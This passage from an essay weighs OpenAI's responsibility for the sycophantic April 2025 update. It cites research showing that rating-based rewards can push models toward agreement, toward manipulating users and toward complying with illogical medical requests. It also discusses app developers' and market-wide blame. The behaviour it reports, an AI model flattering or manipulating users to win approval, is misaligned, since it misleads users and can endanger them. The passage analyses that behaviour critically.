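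How negligent OpenAI was depends on what it could have known at the time. The Facebook documents published in 2021 didn't mention chatbots, but they had already shown that a measure of engagement can promote things its designers didn't ask for. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues reported that people's choices between replies tended to favour agreement, and described ways to test for it. In 2024 Williams and Carroll found that models could learn manipulation from the feedback of simulated users. By the time OpenAI added users' ratings to its reward signal for the April 2025 update, it could have foreseen the risk, though probably not how bad the result would be.

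In the company's defence, the research didn't show that optimising for ratings makes every model more sycophantic, since it had increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others. But this uncertainty was a reason to test the update. OpenAI knew what to look for because its written rules already discouraged sycophancy, and running a few hundred prompts costs little compared with training a model.

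Developers who have trained on users' ratings since then have had a public example to learn from and more evidence of the risks. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100 per cent of the time.

A small firm that builds an app on another company's model may know nothing about the raters or the reward model, so it is less responsible if the model already tends to flatter users. It still chooses its own measure of success, and if it keeps whichever version brings the most people back, it should find out why they return. Where customers leave frank models for flattering ones, no single company sets the selection criterion, and a company that removes the flattery may lose its users to a rival. Each company is then less to blame for the state of the market,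 but it is still responsible for telling users what it knows about its own model.
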